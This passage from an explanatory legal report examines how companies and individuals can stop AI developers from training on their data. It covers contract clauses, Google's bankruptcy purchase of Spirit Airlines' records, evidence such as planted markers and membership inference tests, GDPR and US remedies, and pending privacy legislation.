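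A customer's own staff can unknowingly undo a ban on training by rating an answer or turning on data sharing for one project. The contract should therefore treat feedback like any other material and prevent clicks, settings or new website terms from overriding the ban. Because Anthropic's 2026 retention rule overrode earlier agreements, the customer should also be able to refuse a new model and keep its existing terms.

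The customer then needs a way to check that the vendor is complying with a training ban. IPWatchdog notes that independent auditors examine the security of enterprise services, which is useful evidence of reasonable measures. But a security audit mostly tests whether outsiders can get in. To check compliance with the ban, an auditor has to compare the vendor's training records with the data the customer sent.

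Because deleting documents doesn't change a trained model, the vendor should also confirm in writing at the end of the contract that it trained no shared model on the material, or name any model it did train and withdraw it. A clause with all these parts might read:

> (1) The vendor must not use Customer Material to train, fine-tune, test or improve any model, whoever owns it, except a model that only the customer can use. (2) Customer Material means everything the customer's users enter or connect, every answer, all feedback, and anything made from these, including summaries, artificial examples, and aggregated or de-identified data. It excludes counts and timings that reveal no content. (3) The vendor must delete Customer Material within 30 days, but may keep text that it reasonably suspects shows misuse for 90 days, solely to investigate that misuse. (4) The vendor must bind every subcontractor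 to this clause and is responsible for any breach by them. (5) Only a document signed by the customer's chief legal officer can change this clause, not settings, clicks or online terms. (6) Once a year, an independent auditor must check the vendor's training records against this clause and report to the customer. (7) When the contract ends, the vendor must delete all remaining Customer Material, identify any model it trained in breach of this clause, and stop using that model.

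Vendors would resist the last item most, because one customer's complaint could make the model unavailable to every other customer. A customer with less bargaining power might have to settle for the vendor's promise to leave that customer's material out of the next version.

In the Morgan case, the two sides drafted the same ban differently. Morgan proposed to allow AI tools in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" if their terms didn't permit training or human review. Dominguez Braswell found this vague, and thought the "closed-circuit" requirement dealt with break-ins rather than with what an AI company does itself. The employer's draft banned training but seemed to follow the employer's own contracts with AI vendors so closely that Morgan couldn't tell what it allowed.

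She wrote her own version, which has four requirements for the AI company's contract:

- The company can't store inputs or use them to train or improve its model.
- It can't share them unless the service depends on it.
- Anyone it does share them with must accept equally strict duties.
- It must delete confidential information on request.

Whoever uses the tool must also keep written proof of these terms. Her wording is clear and short enough for a supplier to copy into its own contracts, but it covers inputs but not answers or derived data. A vendor might also read the first requirement as banning the storage of inputs only when it is *for training*, and keep them for other reasons.

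### What vendors' terms and surveys show

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms, which exclude training by default, are better than the weak clause above. AI vendors as a whole seem to ask for broader rights to data. PYMNTS cites an analysis from Stanford Law School's CodeX center, based on data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. It found that vendors claimed rights to use data beyond what the service required in 92% of AI contracts, compared with a market average of 63%. Those rights would include studying how people use a product, so the figure doesn't show that 92% of vendors train on customers' documents. It suggests that a customer should expect a contract to include rights beyond what the service requires and ask for their removal.

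Protests sometimes win partial concessions. After complaints about its retention rule, Anthropic let enterprise customers store the text themselves, though its software still scans what they enter. The change applied to retention, not training.

### Whether contract is enough

There is a good case that contracts are enough to protect large firms. These firms know which information matters, they can pay lawyers to find loopholes, and vendors want their business. A contract can also protect information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Clear limits on AI use may also make firms more willing to share documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* describes a court ruling that restricted AI use partly because litigants might otherwise withhold or redact too much. The main weakness for a large firm is that it may never find out about a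 breach.

Small firms can get the main protection by buying a standard business plan, which excludes training on their data by default. They usually can't negotiate other terms, such as those on audits, feedback or changes to the contract. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that accounts meeting her conditions might be available only to organisations, or cost more than someone without a lawyer could afford.

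The supplier's position is worse, whatever its size, because its customers keep its secrets in their files. It can require each customer to use only AI vendors that have promised not to train. If a customer breaks that rule, the supplier can sue the customer for breach of contract but can't bring that claim against the vendor. The risk also grows with the number of customers. Suppose the supplier has 200 customers, and the chance that an employee pastes the supplier's contract into a personal AI account is 1% a year at each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of this happening at one or more customers in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

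No business contract covers employees' personal accounts. IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms can unknowingly bind their employer to terms that allow training on its information. The employer could argue that the employee had no authority to agree on its behalf, and it may well be right. But the court in Trinidad's case looked at whether she had protected the information, not whether her consent was binding. So even if an employee's consent didn't bind the employer, the employer could still lose trade secret protection if it had done nothing to keep staff off personal accounts.

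## Applying the rules to Google's bid for Spirit Airlines' archive

AI developers can also get a company's information by buying its records, without anyone typing it into a chatbot. Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 while in bankruptcy, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google planned to use the records to improve its products and AI models.

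### What the archive contains

The figures in most press reports match the list of assets Spirit filed with the bankruptcy court on 14 August, which PPC Land (2026) goes through line by line. The totals for emails and Teams messages are round numbers, so they are probably estimates. The often-quoted figure of 20.6 million documents covers only those in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The list has another 17.1 million items from employees' OneDrive storage.

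| Records | Number on the August list |
|---|---|
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts | 100,000,000 |
| Microsoft Teams messages and other items | 500,000,000 |
| SharePoint items | 20,577,677 |
| OneDrive items | 17,082,644 |
| Employee records, going back to 1986 | 175,658 |
| Payroll records | 3,426,618 |
| Invoices | 851,590 |

Spirit left out 97.5 million customer profiles and the records of 50.2 million loyalty members, but the August list still included about 190 million booking records. Spirit later removed its booking, refund, in-flight purchase and wifi systems from the sale, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

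An archive like this is valuable because it shows how people at a company work. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* explains that a developer can follow a problem from the first support ticket, through the emails about it, to the software change and its result. Developers want such examples to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

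### What the judge approved

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale at a hearing on 17 November 2026. He had not entered the written order by the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026). The wording matters because the flight attendants' union agreed to drop its objection only if the order substantially matched terms filed on 9 November.

*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. The article's list doesn't mention payroll records or time cards. The sale still includes the emails and Teams messages.

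A contractor has to de-identify the records before Google receives anything, by removing or changing whatever ties them to a person. Under the August contract, Google could choose the contractor and had to pay it. The contractor had to certify that the result met California's standard for de-identified data and, for health information, the federal health privacy standard, even if neither law would otherwise apply.

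The contractor also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. Suppose it replaces a flight attendant's name with "Person 4471" in every system. Google wouldn't see her name, but it could follow Person 4471 through emails, time cards and crew rosters. A former colleague who remembered who worked a certain late flight could recognise her and then read everything under that number. The earlier tests of masking also showed that removing names often doesn't prevent people from being identified.

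According to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the November terms keep this feature for the remaining records. They also require an independent reviewer, chosen in collaboration with the union, to examine the contractor's assessment of how easily someone could identify passengers or employees. Google must keep the data confidential and not knowingly try to identify anyone. That last requirement would not cover a model that inferred someone's identity without Google instructing it to.

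### The objections and the replies

The Association of Flight Attendants objected that the August deal protected customers better than staff. It called the privacy terms "consumer-facing" (Hong, 2026). The union asked the court to reject the sale unless flight attendants received the same protection as customers, according to TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines*.

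Rep. Hoyle and other members of Congress made a similar complaint in a letter of 8 October to the heads of Google and Spirit (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026). They pointed out that Spirit had collected far more private information about its employees than about its customers. They asked Spirit to leave out payroll records, time cards, any Microsoft 365 content containing flight attendants' information, and voluntary safety reports, in which pilots and other staff disclose hazards and their own mistakes. Staff at other airlines may stop writing such reports if they think the reports might one day be sold.

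Springshot, a software supplier, objected for a different reason, saying that some of the data might be its own intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. Smalley and Airways Magazine don't mention this objection in their accounts of the approval.

Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would scrub the data first. Spirit's banker, Dylan Friesner, also told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information. Both statements describe the archive after de-identification. The original archive plainly contains personal information, since the third party's job is to remove it.

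Friesner added that the estate (the bankrupt company's assets and the people managing them for its creditors) had considered more than price. According to CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*, it wanted a documented and acceptable way to de-identify the data. Mercor, a rival bidder that supplies data to AI developers, at one point offered $5 million if it had to use Google's proposed process and $7 million if it could remove identifying details with its own tools. Mercor may have expected its own tools to preserve more useful detail, or just to save it money. The estate eventually made Mercor the backup bidder at $7.5 million.

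The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, noted that Google has argued in competition cases that search data is nearly impossible to anonymise well enough to share with rivals. That argument doesn't strictly contradict Google's assurance about Spirit's emails, because search queries and office emails carry different risks, but it makes the assurance harder to accept without an independent test.

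### The bankruptcy rule on personal information

In 2005, Congress wrote special rules for selling customer data. The American Bankruptcy Institute traces them to cases like Toysmart's, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell customer information it had promised to keep private.

The main rule is in section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It applies if a company, "in connection with offering a product or a service", has told people that it won't transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy is in effect when the bankruptcy case begins. The estate can then sell the information in only two situations:

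- The sale is consistent with the privacy policy.
- A consumer privacy ombudsman has been able to advise the court, and the judge approves the sale after considering the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown it would break another law.

The ombudsman is an independent adviser and can't veto the sale. The section of the law on the role, reproduced by FindLaw, lets the ombudsman report on the company's privacy policy and on what consumers would gain or lose. In Spirit's case, the ombudsman reported in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. The ombudsman's review did not cover employees, according to Novaknown.

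Employees seem to fall outside the rule because an employer doesn't offer them a product or service when it hires them, so a promise of confidentiality in a staff handbook wouldn't trigger it. The Code's definition of personally identifiable information also focuses on details that people provide to get something for personal, family or household use. A flight attendant who booked a holiday with Spirit would be a consumer when making that booking, but not when writing emails at work.

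A judge can still take employees' interests into account. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered the sale of a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers. The judge thought he must always consider the circumstances of such a sale, whether or not the law required an ombudsman. He also rejected the sellers' argument that a permissive privacy policy freed them from state law. In his view, a bankruptcy estate generally remains bound by the legal and contractual limits that applied to the company before bankruptcy. A New York judge doesn't have to follow that ruling, but it rests partly on Supreme Court cases.

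### Who could have refused

**Passengers** had the most protection. Spirit kept its main customer systems out of the sale, and the ombudsman reviewed what remained. But if Spirit had wanted to sell Google its customer profiles in breach of its privacy policy, the judge could have allowed it even if a passenger objected.

State law may offer less protection against an airline than against other companies, because federal law restricts how states can regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. Crowell & Moring's *California Court Dismisses Complaint Alleging Airline Privacy Violations* describes a case in which California's privacy claim failed for this reason. Passengers' details could also remain in the emails. If a supervisor forwarded a complaint from a passenger who had a seizure on board, only de-identification would protect that passenger.

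**A flight attendant** had no clear individual right to refuse. If she lives in California, the state's privacy act covers information about her job, but not properly de-identified data. She also couldn't delete her work mailbox, whereas about 1.9 million 23andMe customers deleted their accounts after that company filed for bankruptcy.

Flight attendants did much better as a group. Their union could appear in court and delay the sale, and Google agreed to exclude some of the most sensitive records. Non-union staff also benefited from those exclusions, but they had nobody negotiating for them. The result depended on bargaining power and publicity, so employees of a smaller company might not get the same terms.

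**A supplier** whose confidential prices appear in the emails could have objected if its contract with Spirit restricted disclosure. Under the Missouri court's reasoning, Spirit's bankruptcy wouldn't remove that restriction. The supplier could also warn Google before the transfer that the prices were trade secrets, which would make it hard for Google to claim ignorance later. Because this supplier has a chance to act before the training, it is in a stronger position than one whose customer's employee pastes a contract into a chatbot.

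The supplier would have to find out in time, though, and would need to know what was in Spirit's mailboxes. Removing people's names wouldn't hide a fuel price or a maintenance discount, or prevent the kind of knowledge leak Brown describes. The August list included more than 7 billion observations of competitors' fares from a company called Infare. If Spirit had only licensed that data, its right to sell the data would depend on the licence.

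Before it went bankrupt, Spirit could have refused to sell the archive for any reason, because it controlled the records and no law required it to sell. In bankruptcy it had to consider its creditors, who wanted as much money as possible. It could still exclude records or reject a bid with poor privacy terms, but each exclusion might lower the price. Novaknown reports that Spirit's plan also tied payments for its top three executives to the proceeds of asset sales, which gave the people best placed to refuse a sale a financial reason to approve it.

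### The same sale under the GDPR

If a European airline had sold the same archive, the GDPR would have covered both passengers and employees. It has no general exception for bankruptcy. Whoever ran the estate would need a lawful ground to prepare the data and pass it on, and would have to show that AI training was compatible with the reasons the airline had collected it. Employees write work emails to run the airline, so compatibility would be difficult to show for the raw archive.

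Some of the records would be subject to the stricter rules for special category data, which includes health information and trade union membership. An archive of flight attendants' messages would contain a lot of information about union membership. The estate would need an exception for this data, and wanting to pay creditors doesn't qualify as one.

Google's best argument would be that it received only anonymous data. Under the Court of Justice's ruling on Deloitte, pseudonymised records might not be personal data for Google if it had no realistic way to identify anyone. The airline, which could identify people, would still have to tell them about Google. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted new guidelines on anonymisation. According to PPC Land, the test is whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific about the person. Keeping all of Person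 4471's records linked makes that test much harder to pass.

If the data were still personal and the estate relied on legitimate interest, the flight attendant could object individually. The GDPR wouldn't help the supplier, which would have to use the EU's trade secret rules. The GDPR therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent the sale, but the estate would have to justify the sale to employees as well as customers, instead of leaving employees to find a reason to stop it.

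### What is peculiar to bankruptcy

The ombudsman, the auction, the judge's approval and the short deadline for objections all came from bankruptcy law. Spirit filed the auction result at about 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday, although later postponements gave the objectors time to negotiate. Another company, Micro1, later made a higher offer of $12.5 million and said it would exclude sensitive staff records, according to Novaknown. Google kept the deal because the auction had closed.

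Customers can have less protection in bankruptcy than a company promised them. In 2000 the FTC settled with Toysmart on terms that would have let the company sell customer data only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related market that accepted Toysmart's privacy policy. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes those conditions as a template still in use. Google wouldn't meet them, because it bought records without taking over the airline. But the conditions concern customer data, so they wouldn't have protected Spirit's staff.

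The gaps that affected employees and suppliers also exist outside bankruptcy. A healthy American company controls its staff's work emails and can often put them outside privacy statutes by de-identifying them, and no privacy regulator protects its suppliers' prices. Its employees may have more practical influence because the company still needs them. The Next Web reports that Meta paused a programme to collect similar material from its staff after they protested.

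Bankruptcy also made Spirit's plan public. The union's members and staff found it in a court filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. They might never have heard about a private sale. Private sales already seem common among small companies. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, opened a marketplace for their data in April 2026 and reported more than 150 deals by October, according to Novaknown. SimpleClosure tells buyers that personal data and other sensitive information are removed, but employees and suppliers usually have no court hearing where they can check this.

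## Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy

Spirit's staff could fight the sale because they found it in a court filing, but nobody has to file anything in court when a chatbot company adds a chat to a training set. If the manager named in the supply contract accuses the company of training on the note about their illness, the company can answer that the employee had opted out or that its filter removed the note, and the manager can't check. The GDPR requires a company to show that it complied, but this mostly helps once a regulator is investigating. Someone who goes to court alone usually has to bring some evidence first.

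### Company records

The best evidence is the training data. An engineer with access to it can search for a distinctive sentence from the contract and tell fairly clearly whether the contract is there, unless the company has masked or reworded the text. Outsiders need a regulator or a court to make the company run that search.

Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy can take years. Clarifai's founder asked OkCupid for its photos in 2014, in an email that later appeared in court documents. The FTC began investigating only after a *New York Times* article in 2019, according to The Next Web. It then had to go to federal court to make OkCupid hand over information, and didn't settle the case until 2026.

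Private litigants can get records through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have fought over discovery for years. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness hadn't prepared properly and that this had frustrated the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction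 OpenAI* (2026).

The dispute also matters to people outside the newspaper business. When someone in the Netherlands asked for the training data about them, OpenAI told the Irish regulator that it had no index for looking people up. That could be true even if the publishers are right, because a tool that finds copied articles wouldn't necessarily find every mention of a person. Such a tool might well find a sentence from a supply contract, but it's unclear whether anyone could make OpenAI use it.

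### Planted markers and reproduced text

A firm can prepare evidence in advance by hiding a marker, known as a canary or copyright trap, in its documents. Suppose a supplier writes 1,000 odd but natural-looking sentences, puts one chosen at random in the contract and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model was never trained on the planted sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will rate that sentence as more probable than all the others. The choice has to be random, or the company could argue that the supplier picked a sentence any model would rate as probable.

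The supplier should give each customer a different marker, so that a positive result also identifies whose copy leaked. The marker should not look like a password or an account number, because a filter like OpenAI's would probably mask it. Even a good marker may be undetectable if the model saw it only once.

Text that a chatbot reproduces can also be evidence, as the song lyrics were in Munich. It is most convincing when it is long and exists nowhere else. A model could guess a phrase as short as "cost plus 14%". The chatbot might also have found the text on a web page or in a document connected to the user's account, so the supplier should test from a new account with web search turned off. If the chatbot doesn't reproduce the text, that proves little about whether the model was trained on it.

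### Statistical tests

A membership inference test looks for a subtler trace by measuring how predictable a text is to the model. Training on a text makes it more predictable, so an unusually predictable text may have been in the training set. But some texts are predictable anyway. A standard confidentiality clause will be predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on that particular contract.

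Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much this matters. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developer publishes its training data and the order in which the data was used. Their only change was to insert one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The developer's original model showed what would have happened without the insertions.

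In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more predictability than its partner, even though the model encountered it only once. But the gain varied so much between documents that it rarely identified any one of them. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Tests without a second model for comparison detected at most 1.6%, hardly better than flagging documents at random.

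Commercial chatbots run on far larger models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each record tends to leave a weaker signal in larger models, because developers train them on more data and go over it fewer times. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that texts used in training and texts left out overlap too much to separate easily. But the larger models in the Enron study memorised more, so it isn't clear how the OLMo result would change with model size.

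Even a test that seems strict can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a company trained on one record in ten, and a test catches 5% of used records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 records, 100 were used and 900 weren't. The test flags 5 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so only 5 of its 14 flags are right, or about 36%. In general,

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

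where p is the share of records used, t the share of used records the test catches, and f the share of unused records it wrongly flags. In the OLMo experiment, the share was 79% if half the candidates had been used, 17% if one in twenty had, and 0.8% if one in 500 had. A positive result therefore means much more to someone who already has a reason for suspicion, such as a leaked email.

A negative result is almost no evidence that a record wasn't used. In the example, the test leaves 986 records unflagged, and 95 of them (9.6%) were used, compared with 10% before the test, so a company can't clear itself this way either.

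The test is more likely to detect a document that was repeated in the training data. It caught 6% of the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although these figures are rough because each comes from about 100 pairs. A pricing formula that appears in every draft is therefore easier to detect than a single note about an illness. Timing also matters, because documents used early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their measured effect by its end. But the later training that turned the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

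Tests also work much better on collections. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With only an earlier public version of the model for comparison, they needed 87 pairs. A supplier could prepare for such a test by writing two versions of each price schedule, flipping a coin to decide which to send, and keeping the other secret.

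Without such unused counterparts, the supplier could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Training on similar papers also made scientific papers that the model had never seen more predictable, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on other firms' contracts might look as if it had trained on the supplier's.

Most of these tests also need the probability the model gives each token, which chatbot users normally can't see, and a closely matched model trained without the documents, which realistically only the AI company could provide. A judge could order the company to supply both, so the tests are a useful addition to discovery for a firm with many documents. They are of little use to a manager trying to protect one sentence.

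### How litigation overrode users' deletion choices

A user who deletes a chat may destroy the only evidence of what a company did with it. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that deleted chats could contain evidence supporting their case, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the accounts the order covered: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. If the employee had pasted the supply contract into a Plus account that June and deleted it the next day, OpenAI would have had to keep it. OpenAI stored such data separately, let only a small legal and security team see it, and said the order didn't change whose chats it trained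 on. Keeping the contract would therefore have exposed it to lawyers and possible breaches rather than to training.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were.

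The publishers also wanted to read chats, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says they first demanded 1.4 billion. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of a de-identified sample of 20 million. The article says OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only chats involving the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

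Both judges considered users' privacy but saw enough protection in the small sample, the de-identification, and an order restricting what the publishers could do with the chats. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily. He thought even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter, because OpenAI might use them to defend itself.

OpenAI complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating books and articles. OpenAI must de-identify these logs too.

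The safeguards do offer protection, and if OpenAI drew the first sample at random from tens of billions of logs, any one chat had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in it. But nobody asked the users, and the manager wasn't a user at all. De-identification might also leave the pricing formula in the logs. The judges' reasoning could help a person suing over training, who could now cite this case to request logs, but that would reduce the privacy of everyone else whose chats are in the sample.

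### Fines and orders under the GDPR

For the most serious breaches, European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €400 million.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, and annulled it in full a year later.

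The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI without deciding whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was about jurisdiction. When a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante issued its fine nine months later. It argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that it should have transferred the whole case to the Irish regulator.

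ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the allegations. The rule usefully spares companies from conflicting decisions by several regulators in the same case. But it also lets a company move a pending case to another country by setting up there before the decision, so everyone affected has to wait again.

Ireland's regulator has sometimes acted quickly. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts from that May to the start of August, and it made the commitment permanent in September. X paid no fine, and the commitment left open what should happen to any model already trained on the posts. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

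With Meta, the same regulator relied on delay, safeguards and a progress report. It had the power to be harsher over AI training, and has fined Meta heavily for other things, including €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, regulators can also order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the model itself.

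### American orders to delete a model

In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under another name. The FTC alleged that it had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the remedy an "important course correction", according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces it to the earlier Cambridge Analytica case, which involved a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

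Deleting a model removes both the data it memorised and the commercial benefit of having used that data, and nobody has to prove that unlearning worked. But the models in these cases each did a narrow job for one firm. If the training data for a general chatbot with millions of users included some chats that were used unlawfully, a judge would be far more reluctant to order its deletion. The judge seems more likely to order the company to withdraw that version when the next one is ready.

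The FTC doesn't always ask for deletion; its OkCupid settlement, for example, doesn't require it. Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of anything, told the agency in April 2026 that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

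### Damages and the need to show harm

People who sue for money have to show that the training hurt them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue over the false alerts because the agency had sent their reports to outside businesses, but not the others, whose alerts had stayed in the agency's files. A company will argue that the same reasoning prevents someone from suing over an illness recorded in a model's weights but never revealed in an answer.

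In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers California let Facebook users sue over the profits Facebook had made by tracking them, although they hadn't lost any money. Facebook later settled for $90 million and agreed to delete the data. An AI company also profits from what it learns, so users could make a similar claim, but they would need some evidence that it had trained on their chats. The Gemini plaintiffs lost their first round because they couldn't point to any message that Google's AI had read.

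Some laws set damages in advance, which avoids arguments about the value of a secret. California's wiretap act allows $5,000 for each violation, so a class of 100,000 people could in theory claim $500 million. Copyright law also has fixed damages, which led to the largest payment connected with AI training so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies it had downloaded. People whose words are in chat logs have no list to check, as those authors did for their books.

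The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR entitles someone to compensation only if it caused damage, though the damage needn't be serious. Germany's highest civil court accepted the following year that losing control of one's data can count as damage. It suggested about €100 for people whose Facebook details had leaked, a sum few people would sue for on their own.

### Injunctions in trade secret cases

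The supplier has better remedies if it can prove misappropriation. A US court can order a company to stop using a secret and to take steps to protect it. It can also award the owner's losses and the company's gains, plus extra damages of up to twice that amount if the company acted wilfully and maliciously. EU courts can order the destruction of files that contain the secret. An AI company that had trained in good faith on text that a user pasted in would surely ask an EU court to let it pay compensation instead. The court can allow this if the company didn't know and had no reason to know that someone had obtained the secret unlawfully, and if an injunction would do the company disproportionate harm.

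Judges tend to apply these orders to specific files and people before restricting a whole product. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of using designs that an engineer had taken when he left Waymo. The judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep the engineer away from work on the disputed laser sensors, but let its self-driving programme continue. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A supplier could hope for a similar order removing its contract from the training set, which would keep the contract out of future models. It would need stronger evidence to have an existing model withdrawn.

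### Possible sanctions and actual payments

| Remedy | Most a company could face | Result so far | Does it reach the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, later annulled | No |
| GDPR order | Erasure of the model | X's permanent commitment not to use certain posts | It can, but X's commitment covered only the posts |
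| FTC deception case | No fine for a first breach, but deletion of models | Everalbum had to delete its models; OkCupid paid nothing | Yes, if the FTC asks for deletion |
| California wiretap claim | $5,000 per violation | Otter case still pending in August 2026 | Money mainly; a settlement could add deletion |
| Trade secret claim | Up to three times losses and gains, plus an injunction | Uber's $245 million settlement, not about AI training on user data | It can, if the judge bans use of the model |
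| Contract claim | Usually losses, often capped by the contract | Depends on the agreement | Only if the contract or a judge requires withdrawal |

Fines for training on legally doubtful data are rare, and a company will probably have replaced the model by the time it is fined. The risk of losing a model that customers still depend on should worry the company more, even if judges would seldom order it. That threat is credible only if the company has kept records of which data went into which model, and at present the company itself usually decides how good those records are.

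## Judging the privacy bills now before legislatures

Companies rarely face penalties for training on legally doubtful data, partly because lawyers still dispute what the rules allow. Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington are considering new rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus would add provisions on AI development to the GDPR for the first time. In the United States, the SECURE Data Act would create a national privacy law and override state privacy laws. An older Senate bill would require consent before training. None had become law by early December 2026.

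### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Under its Article 88c, processing personal data that a company needs to develop or operate AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests" unless another law explicitly requires consent or people's interests and rights outweigh the company's. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) reproduces the quoted wording. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, but the GDPR doesn't mention AI.

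In exchange, companies would have had to tell people more about the training and give them an "unconditional right to object", which they could use without giving the personal reasons that current law requires. If the manager named in the supply contract had known about the training, they could have stopped it with a one-line letter.

Parts of the article were badly drafted. One safeguard required companies "to protect against non-disclosure" of personal data left in a model, though the drafters must have meant disclosure. The mistake was still in the Council's draft seven months later.

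Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the EDPS supported the idea in February 2026, provided the law included safeguards. Some governments were less supportive. Latvia, in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), objected that special rules for one technology undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tools a company uses.

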